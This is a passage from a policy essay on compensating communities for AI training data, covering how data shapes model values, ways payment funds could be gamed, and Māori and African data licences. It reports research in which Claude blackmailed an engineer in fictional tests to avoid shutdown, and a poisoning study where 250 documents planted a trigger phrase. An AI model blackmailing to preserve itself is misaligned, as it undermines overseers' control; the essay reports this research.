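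This is strong evidence that pretraining text can affect a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. But the effect may not carry over to a community's norms, because the documents described how an AI behaves, and the models were AI systems, so the descriptions applied directly to them. A Yoruba novel describes how people behave in Ibadan, and a model could learn from it that Yoruba people respect their elders without becoming more respectful itself.

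There is some evidence that training data affects a model's politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng, Chan Young Park and colleagues gave two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, extra pretraining on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally shifted towards the new text's politics, though mostly by a small amount. The questionnaire has the weaknesses that Röttger and colleagues described, but the researchers also tested the models on practical tasks. Models trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hate speech against groups such as black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at recognising it against white people and men.

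If that also holds for current models, it matters that reputable and centrist news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than right-leaning sites do. But both models were tiny by today's standards, and neither had the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers also trained the models on the partisan text last, which may have given it more influence than if they had mixed it into the original pretraining text.

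Nobody seems to have published a test of whether adding a community's text to pretraining changes a model's default advice after normal post-training. This is the experiment a compensation scheme most needs.

### How example answers set a model's stances

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models repeatedly during this stage to see when the models' stances changed.

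The study used two popular sets of examples. WildChat contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, while Alpaca contains AI-generated instructions and answers. With WildChat, the smallest Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, neutrality barely changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the difference came from the examples.

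WildChat and Alpaca were meant to make models follow instructions, not to teach values. But about 72% of the WildChat items that Bhatia and colleagues examined were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca items were supportive. The models picked up these attitudes as they learned to follow instructions.

WildChat also shows why it can be hard to decide whom to pay. Members of the public wrote the questions, but GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, which tended not to take sides. A scheme that paid members of the public for this data would pay them for a stance that came from OpenAI's model.

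After supervised fine-tuning, many developers train on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. Bhatia and colleagues found that two standard preference datasets changed stances much less, and they call the effect minimal to none. That description is fair for abortion, where support rose by 5 to 11 points. But on climate change, one training method raised support by 27 points, a larger effect than Alpaca had on immigration.

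Their explanation for the generally small changes is convincing. In the standard sets, the better and worse answers usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. If a rater thinks both answers to a question about immigration are wrong, she can only choose the one she finds better written.

To check this, they generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, a training method called DPO raised a model's support for immigration by 53 points. With the same preferences, a second method, SimPO, raised it by 15 points, and a third, PPO, didn't change it. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its earlier answers, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Raters can therefore express a clear view and still have no effect because of a training setting they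 don't see.

The kind of example also matters if the aim is to teach a model one culture's norms. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained separate versions of a model on World Values Survey answers from ten cultures, then tested how well each version recognised text that people in each culture find offensive. Ideally, the Korean version should do best on Korean text, the Turkish version on Turkish text, and so on. They measured this as

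distinctiveness = average over all cultures of (score of the culture's own version ÷ best score of any version on that culture's text)

If the Korean version scores 36 on Korean text and the Turkish version scores 40 on the same text, Korea contributes 36/40, or 0.9, to the average. An average of 1 means that every culture's own version did best.

With survey answers alone, Llama's result was 0.76. Adding NormAd's scenes of everyday behaviour raised it to 0.89, and raised Gemma's from 0.81 to 0.83 and Qwen's from 0.92 to 0.94. Adding Wikipedia articles to the survey answers helped Llama slightly and made the other two slightly less distinct. Recognising an insult is only one part of understanding a culture, and two of the three improvements are small. Still, a community that wants a model to follow its norms should probably start with accounts of how people behaved and what others thought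 of it, rather than a survey of its members' opinions.

### Whose ratings count

American opinion polls give one reason to think that raters do influence values. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained only on internet text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models that had also learned from human feedback came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. Santurkar and colleagues noted that this matched what OpenAI had reported about its raters, many of whom had degrees. But OpenAI also wrote the raters' instructions and chose the example answers, so the raters may not have caused the shift.

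The PRISM project gives a better idea of how much raters differ. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries had 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants saw replies from up to four models to each opening message and rated them on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". They could talk about anything, but the researchers asked them to discuss their values and controversial subjects in some conversations.

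People in different regions preferred different models. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than in the whole sample, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this may be chance, because the rankings also varied a lot between random groups of 100 people. The topics people asked about don't fully explain the differences. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked near-identical questions about whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

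They then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. In the American sample, a model chosen by 100 men generally served the population worse than one chosen by a representative group of 100 people. A model chosen by 100 white people served the population as a whole slightly better than the representative group's choice, but it served people who weren't white worse. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would have missed the worse result for people who weren't white.

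No choice could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when its reply was among the four, compared with 25% by chance. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI should reflect their values. They rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, with a very wide spread, whereas nearly everyone thought factual accuracy was important.

PRISM probably understates how much people differ around the world. All the participants spoke English and worked through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. They rated finished models, and Kirk and colleagues did not train a new model on the ratings. PRISM therefore shows that people want different things from a model, but not that recruiting different raters would produce a model that better meets those wants.

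A later project from Meta suggests that a different data mix might not change a model's values. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. When the answers raters choose from are so alike, even a perfectly representative group can't teach a model the full range of their views. The researchers therefore generated more varied answers and used them to collect almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries.

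This fits what Bhatia and colleagues found in the older preference sets. The people who write the answers have more influence than the people who rank them. Hiring more raters from Kenya or Bolivia, at any wage, will do little to make a model reflect their communities' norms if every answer they see expresses the same American view in slightly different words.

### The developer's written principles

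A developer can also write down how it wants a model to behave and generate training data from that description. Anthropic has a long document of this kind, called Claude's constitution. Apart from an experiment with a public vote, the company has chosen the principles itself.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on such principles changed Claude. The researchers tested the model in fictional situations where it could get its way by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

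An even more efficient set of examples looked nothing like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. A model trained on three million tokens of these conversations scored as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled them, and it behaved better on a broader set of checks.

Claude wrote these examples, drafting each answer and then revising it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the revision, the misconduct rate stayed at 19%. The people who wrote the constitution therefore had a great deal of influence through a very small amount of text. Because no outside contributor wrote the examples, a scheme that paid for new training data would not have paid anyone for them.

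The same work also suggests that pretraining matters. Kutasov and colleagues think the misconduct arose because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and didn't cover situations where the model acts on its own. They think that in those situations it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about dangerous machines. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, written in the style of pretraining text, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is scored.

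A more recent assessment from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training generalised much better than others. But it suggests that even Anthropic can't rely on its constitution to govern everything Claude does.

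Most people everywhere would agree that Claude shouldn't blackmail anyone, so these tests reveal little about norms that differ between communities. They don't show whether the constitution would override what a model had learned from Yoruba text about duties to parents, or whether the two would conflict.

### Whether paying for text buys only knowledge

Paying for pretraining text may add to what a model knows about a community, while raters and developers still decide how the model behaves by default. If so, a levy that paid for a million pages of Yoruba writing would help the model answer questions about the Yoruba but would not change its values.

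The best evidence for this view is that models with identical pretraining quickly took different stances on immigration after training on different example answers. Durmus and colleagues also got a model to answer as people in other countries would just by asking it to. The model already had that knowledge, so more text about those countries might not have changed its default answers.

The best evidence that the effects of pretraining text on behaviour survive post-training comes from an experiment by Tice and colleagues. Their models were small and had far less post-training than leading models get. But Kutasov and colleagues saw something similar in Claude, a leading commercial model, which reverted to behaviour learned in pretraining in situations its later training didn't cover.

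There are bound to be many such gaps for everyday norms. Developers write examples about immigration, abortion and blackmail because they expect trouble on those topics. They are much less likely to have written any about how long a guest should stay, or what to say to a neighbour whose child has failed an exam. If alignment training often works only in narrow contexts, a model's manners may depend mostly on its pretraining data. So the view that text gives a model only knowledge is probably right about the controversies developers worry about and less reliable for ordinary life. This is conjecture for now, because tests of models' stances cover controversies and hardly anyone has tested their manners.

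Raters also have less influence than this view implies. In most of the evidence, the people or models that wrote the example answers had more influence than those that chose between them. A community that wants to change a model's defaults would probably do better to write good answers to its members' questions than to supply raters or more web pages.

Writing those answers need not cost much. The three million tokens of advice that changed Claude's behaviour are about 2.25 million English words. People writing 500 words an hour for $20 an hour could produce that much for $90,000, a small fraction of the $2.2 million grant that paid for the African Next Voices recordings. Nobody knows whether that much text would be enough to teach a model a community's norms, and a developer would first have to agree to train on it.

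## How the payments could be gamed

A community could write a few million words of example answers cheaply, but a chatbot could write them for even less, so a fund that pays for such answers would need to check who wrote them. Paying each claimant the same amount rewards people who register twice, and paying by measured value rewards people who distort the measurement. The developers who pay into a fund can also cheat.

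### Registering under several names

In a false-name attack, one contributor poses as several to collect more money. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows that Shapley values can reward this even when nobody copies anything. Suppose A owns recordings of Yoruba speech, B owns the transcripts, and a developer needs both to train a speech model. The two datasets are worth 1 together and nothing separately, so A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2. A then registers half of its recordings under a second name. If the model needs both halves, there are now three registered contributors and the developer needs all of them. Each gets 1/3, so A collects 2/3 for the same recordings.

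If n contributors are all essential and one of them splits into k essential identities, its payment is multiplied by

gain = nk ÷ (n + k − 1)

In the example, n and k are both 2, so the gain is 4/3. With ten essential contributors, one that splits into five would collect about 36% of the money instead of 10%.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can always pay reported identities their exact Shapley values and also prevent people from profiting by splitting. Their proof uses the example of A and B, in which exact Shapley values pay A 1/2 before the split and 1/3 per identity after it, for a total of 2/3. The theorem applies only to exact Shapley values calculated from the names people report, so a fund could avoid it by finding out who really owns the data or by using another formula.

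In this example, the Banzhaf value prevents A from gaining by splitting only if the fund leaves some of its money unpaid. After the split, each of the three identities has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so A still has 1/2 in total, but the values add up to only 3/4. If the fund rescales them to pay out all its money, each identity gets 1/3 and A again collects 2/3.

Charging a fee for each identity can limit how many names a contributor splits into, because each extra name brings in less than the one before. If A and B share $1 million, A's second name adds about $167,000, its third $83,000 and its fourth $50,000. If each extra name cost $60,000, A would stop at three. But if a thousand contributors are all essential, a second name brings in almost as much as the first, and a fee high enough to prevent splitting would take nearly all of an honest contributor's payment.

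Contributors to a real model are rarely all essential, so splitting usually gains them less than this. Checking identity documents might work better than a fee, since an honest person needs to be checked only once. But it would exclude people without documents, who may be common in the communities a fund most wants to reach.

### Paying for clusters of similar data

Burnat and Davidson's remedy values data without relying on the names attached to it. Software compares all submissions and groups nearly identical items into clusters. It keeps one version of any duplicated item, calculates a Shapley value for each cluster, and divides the cluster's payment among the accounts that supplied it. Ten copies of a folk tale under ten names would then earn roughly as much in total as one copy.

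They tested this on artificial data, with eight contributors who each held 60 examples. The table shows the cheater's total payment as a multiple of what the same contributor would have earned honestly.

| Payment rule | Splitting data among three names | Copying data under false names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payment per name | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal payment per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.35 |
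| Banzhaf, not rescaled | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Shapley for clusters | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley, with true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Clustering made copying slightly unprofitable but did not stop clean splits, where each name holds different material. One half of A's recordings may be no more similar to the other half than to a stranger's recordings, so the software has no basis for linking them. A fund would need other evidence of common ownership, such as shared bank details.

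Equal payment per name was the easiest rule to exploit, which is a serious problem for a fund that pays every claimant the same amount, however fair that may be in principle. Leave-one-out discouraged both attacks, but its results varied a lot between runs.

The software can also group honest contributors together. Two translators of the same epic may choose many of the same words, and poets in one tradition of praise poetry may share whole lines. The fund would then treat them as one contributor. If it divided their payment equally by name, a translator who registered three names would get three-quarters of the money and the other translator a quarter. When Burnat and Davidson set the software to group items too readily, splitting earned 1.84 times the honest payment, more than it earned with no clustering. Dividing a cluster's money by the number of distinct items each account supplied,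 instead of by name, reduced this kind of problem.

The right similarity threshold also depended on the material. Clustering worked at thresholds of 0.90 and above for one set of images, and at 0.90 and below for a set of news texts. A fund would probably have to test its threshold for each language and genre. The near-copies in these experiments were originals with small random changes to their numerical form, so the results don't show that clustering would catch someone who has a chatbot reword a whole book.

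### Other defences against copying

Copying can pay even when no contributor is essential. In the earlier three-archive example, if A registers a second copy of its news archive under a false name, A's total Shapley value rises from 40 to about 53, while B's falls from 40 to about 27. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) describes the same problem with two sellers of identical data. If one of them makes a copy, that seller gets two-thirds of the money without improving the model.

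Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that this problem is general. If data adds less to a large collection than to a small one, and a copy adds nothing to a collection that already has the original, then registering a copy never lowers a contributor's total Shapley payment. In their example, a contributor adds 3 points on its own, 2 on average when one other contributor has joined, and 1 when two have. One copy raises its total Shapley value from 2 to 7/3. Its Banzhaf total stays at 2, and by their formula a second copy would reduce it to 1.5. Rescaling causes trouble here too, because in the archive example A's two copies together keep a Banzhaf value of 40 while B's value falls from 40 to 20, so A would get half the fund after rescaling.

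A market can also discourage copying by charging sellers for each name they use. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) proposes a market where anyone who sells data must also submit a task, pay a participation fee and buy a model for that task. A seller who enters copied data under a false name must do all of this again, and the price of the extra model offsets what the copied data earns. This could suit a group of hospitals that pool their scans because they all want a better model for detecting cancer. It suits a village selling recordings much less, because the village may have no task for a model to do. Falconer and colleagues make a similar criticism.

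An earlier rule pays less for data that resembles other data, but it leaves part of the money unspent. A seller could also still copy a rival's data to lower the rival's pay, if it cared more about hurting the rival than about its own income. A large news group might do this to a small competitor.

Falconer and colleagues' own solution changes how the market estimates a model's performance when some data is missing. The usual method guesses the missing values from the data that remains, so the market credits a copy for information in the original. Their method breaks this link between the missing and remaining data, and they prove that copying then brings no gain. The proof covers fairly simple regression models, which they tested on wind power forecasts, and would be hard to extend to text in a language model.

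### Shell companies

A fund that values each company's data as one unit gives companies a reason to split up. Suppose publishers X and Y each own two equally useful archives. A model scores 60 points with one archive, 80 with two, 90 with three and 96 with all four. X and Y each have a Shapley value of 48. If X moves one archive to a subsidiary, the fund counts three companies, the combined value of X and its subsidiary rises to 54, and Y's value drops to 42.

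Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack and show that it is profitable on average when the benefit of extra data levels off in roughly this way. They propose valuing each item separately and paying each company the total for the items it owns, so that X gets 48 however many subsidiaries it creates. They prove that this is the only rule that meets Shapley's conditions, adapted for groups, and makes a group's value independent of how everyone else is organised.

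This rule would also stop a data coalition from earning more by posing as two smaller ones. But even with the shortcut, the number of test models grows at least as fast as the number of items, so the rule would be too expensive to use on a large collection of books. It also doesn't prevent copying, because each copy is a new item. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two methods by clustering similar items first, then adding up the values of the clusters each company owns. The fund would still have to decide who owns a cluster that several accounts supplied.

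### Overstated value and misreported costs

Contributors who keep control of their data can distort the measurement of its value. In federated learning, organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their records. To value each organisation's data, a coordinator retrains the model on different combinations of the organisations' data and relies on them to use the right records each time. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a participant can exploit this reliance.

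Suppose a hospital has ten files. When the coordinator tests the model without the first file, the hospital secretly corrupts the other nine. The model does badly, so the first file appears vital. The hospital can repeat this for every file. In experiments, similar attacks raised a participant's Shapley value by up to 210% and its leave-one-out value by a factor of about 10,000.

Zheng and colleagues propose a variant, Truth-Shapley, under which participants do best by using their real data. More simply, a fund could take a fixed copy of the data before measuring anything. That would be reasonable for published books, but it would defeat the purpose of federated learning, which is to let participants train a model without handing over their data. A community that wants to keep control of its recordings of religious ceremonies might refuse to take part.

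Sellers may also lie about what their data costs to provide. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, model a market where sellers report their costs, including the cost of lost privacy, and those who report lower costs sell more. If payments are based on leave-one-out or Shapley values, sellers can generally earn more by reporting a false cost. The developer then buys the wrong mix of data at the wrong prices.

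Fan and colleagues recommend payment rules that remove this incentive, including one named after the economist Roger Myerson. Suppose a developer would buy a community's recordings at any reported cost up to $50 an hour. Under Myerson's rule, the developer pays $50 an hour even if the community reports a lower cost. A community whose true cost is $30 gains nothing by claiming $45, and one whose true cost is $60 would lose $10 an hour by claiming $40. They prove that this rule costs the buyer least among those that give sellers no reason to lie and leave none of them worse off.

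The developer in this example still pays $50 for something it might have bought for $31 by bargaining hard. That helps a community with no other buyer, because the price depends on what the recordings are worth to the developer rather than on how little the community would accept.

### Machine-made filler

In the music industry, a common pool that pays by volume has already been gamed. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs. He then used as many as 10,000 fake accounts at a time to play them, according to Compton (2026) in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*. The scheme ran from 2017 to 2024, and Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million* reports that he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64.

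The Washington Times (2026) explained that Smith needed so many songs because streaming services would have noticed an enormous number of plays for just one. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that his accounts generated 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023. Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, that would be about 400 plays each, which an obscure band might get from real listeners.

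A music distributor flagged Michael Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018, but the payments continued for six more years, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026. Observers have called his the first American criminal case over AI-assisted streaming fraud, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) announced his 18-month sentence in October. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

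His royalties came out of a pool that would otherwise have gone to other musicians. A fixed data fund would have the same weakness. Paying a cheat doesn't raise its total spending, so its managers may feel little pressure to investigate, and each honest contributor loses too little to notice.

A data fund could be easier to cheat than a streaming service. Smith had to fake an audience, but a fund that pays by the token doesn't require anyone to read the text. If the €100 million fund described earlier paid equally for each of its trillion tokens, a million tokens would earn €100. A cheat who could generate them with a model for €5 would keep €95.

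Giving each language an equal share of the fund makes the problem worse if the fund then divides that share by token. Text in the largest language would earn about €37 per million tokens and text in the smallest about €6,667, so the rule that most helps the smallest language would also attract the most filler to it. The fund would probably also find it hardest to hire reviewers for that language. Developers would get more text in the language to train on, but the model-written filler would reflect few of its speakers' norms.

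Streaming services can detect at least some of this. The French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On the busiest days, these songs make up more than half of new uploads. They account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. It pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fake. By July 2026 it was also deleting AI songs that were linked to fake plays or that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

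These figures exclude any fraud that Deezer missed, and Deezer has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its detection software. Listeners can't replace the software. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't distinguish AI-made songs from a human one in a blind test.

Detectors of AI-written text can make mistakes that hurt the people a fund is meant to help. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Newer detectors may be better, but a fund should test a detector on each language before using it to reject claims.

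Paid raters and writers may use chatbots to do their work. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers doing a summarising task had used a language model for it. A developer could pay people in Nairobi for their judgement of a difficult family situation and receive a chatbot's judgement instead. Recorded conversations are harder to fake than typed answers, at least if an organiser who knows the speakers is present. Karya's cap on each worker's earnings also limits how much one cheat can take.

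### False claims of ownership

A cheat can collect unclaimed payments for other people's work without making anything. US prosecutors in Arizona found that two men had collected more than $23 million in YouTube royalties, nearly three times what Smith took, by falsely claiming to control over 50,000 songs. They didn't need fake listeners because real people were already playing the music.

Registers of copyrighted books make this kind of fraud harder, but forum posts, family recordings and traditional songs usually have no register. Someone who downloaded a village's wedding songs could claim them before anyone in the village heard of the fund. Clustering would reveal that two accounts had submitted the same songs, but not which of them had the right to do so. (A publisher that keeps an author's share is a different problem, since its claim may be perfectly legal.)

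The fund could publish each claim, wait a year before paying, and hold the money if somebody objects. This protects only people who hear about the claim in time, so the fund would also need local organisations to look for contested recordings. For songs that belong to a whole community, it could pay for a community archive or school programme instead of paying the first person to claim them.

### Text supplied for influence

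People who cheat for money will generally stop when cheating costs more than it earns, but people who want influence may be willing to lose money. A government that wants chatbots to describe its war favourably, or a company that wants them to recommend its vitamins, might pay every registration fee and consider the influence worth the money.

Propagandists may already be writing for AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, about a third of the time. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a rate of about 5% and suggested that chatbots cite such sites mainly when better sources have little on a subject. These tests can't separate what a chatbot retrieved from what its model learned in training, so they are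 weak evidence that propaganda changed a model's values.

The amount of text needed depends on the aim. In October 2025, Anthropic and two British research institutes reported that 250 documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase. Changing a model's general outlook presumably takes much more text, at least in English. It might not take much in a language with little writing. A government could easily have a model write ten times as many words as African Next Voices recorded in each language.

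Payment could make this worse by refunding part of the cost. It might also make propaganda look more respectable if developers check licensed text less carefully than scraped pages. But a claimant has to give a name and a bank account, unlike the owner of an anonymous website. If a fund published its payments, a journalist could notice, for example, that one foundation had supplied a third of the Hausa text, and find out who finances that foundation.

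The payment records would cover only people who ask for money. A state can put its articles on the open web and let developers collect them for free. Partisan sites already refuse AI crawlers much less often than neutral ones. Payment therefore probably adds little to the risk in pretraining, and it might reduce it if it persuaded reputable sites to let crawlers back in.

Paying outsiders for post-training data could create a bigger risk. Example answers appear to influence a model's stances more than raters' choices do, and outsiders can't usually add answers to a developer's training set. A scheme that paid communities to write them would let anyone who could pass as a community's representative add answers. But these datasets can be small enough for people to read in full. At 250 words a minute, one person could read 2.25 million words in 150 hours. A fund could afford to have several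 people from different parts of the community read every answer.

Some attempts to influence a model are legitimate. A Yoruba elders' association that writes advice about respecting parents is trying to change how models behave, and a fund for wider representation should welcome it. Unlike a covert campaign, the association is open about who it is and whom it represents. The fund should therefore require suppliers to disclose who finances them. It could also limit how much of a language's text any one supplier provides, with exceptions for bodies such as a national library that may hold most of what exists.

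Burnat and Davidson warn that if a developer trains on everything people submitted, duplicates can have extra influence on the model even when they earn no extra money. The developer would have to remove the duplicates from the training data as well as from the payment calculation.

### How developers could pay less

If a developer pays for the sources it reports using, it can save money by leaving some out. A publisher could test for this by planting an invented fact in an article and checking whether the model repeats it. But a model may not reproduce something that appeared only once in its training data, so a negative result proves little. An independent audit of the developer's download records and stored data would be more reliable, especially if the law imposed large penalties for undeclared sources.

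A flat levy removes most of a developer's reason to hide sources but creates a reason to hide revenue. A company that sells a chatbot and online storage together for $20 a month could attribute $18 of that to storage. To prevent this, the law could apply the levy to the full $20 unless the company showed what customers pay for storage alone.

Developers can also use synthetic data to hide where a model's knowledge came from. Suppose a developer trains one model on copyrighted novels, has it write a million stories, and trains a second model on those stories. The second model's source list contains no novels, though it may have learned much from them indirectly. The developer should have to record which model wrote each synthetic dataset, so that the first model's sources also count as sources for the second. Tracing those sources is harder when another company made the first model and keeps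 its training data secret. The scheme could charge a standard rate for synthetic text whose sources can't be traced.

Under a design like EDVEX, where the price can depend on how much the data improves a model, a developer could also pay less by choosing test questions the model can already answer. With a fixed fund, changing the test doesn't reduce the total, but it can move money between contributors. A developer could choose a test that favours an archive owned by one of its subsidiaries.

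Ohrimenko and colleagues deal with this by having the marketplace train the model. Each buyer gets a version that is good only at the task it submitted, so a hospital that submitted an easy test to save money would get a model useless for difficult cases. Large AI companies train their own models, so a levy fund couldn't use this check. It would need an independent panel, with members from the communities whose data is at stake, to write the test.

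Contributors shouldn't see the questions either. In the example with 20 Yoruba questions, someone who knew them could submit 20 sentences containing the answers and take half of the Yoruba archive's payment. But secrecy conflicts with the method of calculating Shapley values that takes the least compute, because the developer needs the test material while it trains the model. The panel could keep a second test secret and use it afterwards to check whether the first gave reasonable results.

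Measuring contributions before post-training would stop a developer from using that stage to cut royalties, and so would paying a fixed fee.

False names can help buyers as well as sellers. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes buyers who submit artificially low bids under several identities to push prices down. Limiting the number of bids per buyer doesn't help if the exchange can't tell who the buyers are. But an exchange for AI training data would have far fewer buyers than contributors, and most of the buyers would be registered companies. The exchange could therefore reasonably require each buyer to prove who owns it before bidding.

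## Designing for wider representation and testing the result

A fund that keeps out cheats can still pay mostly the communities that models already represent well. To change this, a designer can reserve money for small communities, pay more for scarce material, pay groups or archives instead of individuals, or give communities a say in how models behave. Each option requires somebody to decide who speaks for a community.

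### Five ways to widen representation

A reserved share would protect a group like the smallest one in the three-language fund from rules that divide money by existing text or current users. Larger groups would get less, and the fund would have to list the eligible communities and find an organization for each language to receive the money. Suppose the fund sets aside $20 million a year and divides it equally among 100 languages. Each gets $200,000, enough for about 830 hours of recordings at African Next Voices' apparent cost. That is $40 per speaker for a language with 5,000 speakers and four cents per speaker for one with five million.

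If a fund pays higher rates for scarce material, anyone who has the material can sell it, so nobody has to represent the community. But one person can then sell a recording that others think nobody should sell. The rate should fall gradually as the collection grows. If it drops from $10 to $1 per thousand words at ten million words, suppliers will rush to sell whatever they have just before the collection reaches that size. English is abundant, but the English that Glasgow teenagers speak to each other may not be, and a fund that counts only languages would miss it.

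Paying a coalition gives people with similar data some bargaining power and makes their contribution easier to measure. It also gives control of the money to the coalition's officers, who may just have been the first to register. The fund could require elections and published accounts. A right to leave would help less, because the coalition would still have everyone else's recordings of the same language.

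Archives and language bodies can look after material whose makers are dead or unknown, though living contributors may receive none of the money. Many official language bodies promote a standard form of the language, so paying only them could produce many textbooks but no everyday conversation, such as the talk at a market stall. Some governments also mistreat the minorities whose archives they run. A fund should therefore be free to pay a foreign university or an association of speakers living abroad.

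A say in how models behave is the most direct way to influence their values, and it costs little money. But a developer has to accept principles it might not have chosen, and choosing the wrong representatives does more harm than it does when a fund pays for recordings, where the mistake wastes money. If a developer takes its norms from the wrong body, young Yoruba women may read in the model's answers that their community expects something many of its members reject.

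Elders, clergy, teachers and young people online will often disagree about who should represent their community. Choosing representatives by lot is fair, but few small languages have a list of speakers to draw from. A reasonable compromise is to recognise a body for three years at a time, publish its claim to represent the community, and hear objections before renewing its recognition.

### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence

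Some communities have set their own terms without waiting for a fund. Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. Its article *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* describes its more than 30 years of projects in Māori and other Indigenous languages. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that about 2,500 people had recorded some 300 hours of Māori for Te Hiku Media in ten days, and that the broadcaster had used the recordings to train a speech recognition system.

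*Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, the broadcaster is the guardian of the recordings that people share through Rongo, its pronunciation app. It may use them to improve its own models, but only for purposes that fit Māori values and help revive, preserve and promote the language. A separate version covers Kaituhi, its transcription tool, and Te Hiku Media treats any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models with the tool as a violation. Outsiders can request access, and *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* gives priority to Indigenous communities and people committed to supporting them.

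The licence is mainly a way to control use, not to charge for it. It leaves most decisions to one organisation, which works because that organisation has a long record with its community. A newly formed data company could copy the wording but would not have the same trust.

### Two licences for African languages

The terms of the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License depend on where the user is, as Tarkowski (2026) explains in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*. Users in Africa and in any other country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income can use the data freely if they credit the source and share adapted versions under the same licence. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the data's provider chooses, such as money, computing power or training for local researchers.

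CIPIT, a Kenyan research centre, helped draft the licence. Its *NOODL* reports that researchers at Maseno University in Kenya first used the licence in 2025, for recordings of Dholuo, which has about five million speakers. People who had helped make the dataset chose the licence in workshops. Tarkowski knew of no other dataset under it by April 2026 and doubts that a community could easily enforce it. CIPIT's summary, *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, describes limits on commercial use, but Tarkowski finds no general limit of that kind in the legal text.

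The national income test also has an odd result. Because China does not count as high-income, Alibaba could train on the Dholuo recordings without giving anything back, while a small Portuguese university would owe Maseno a benefit.

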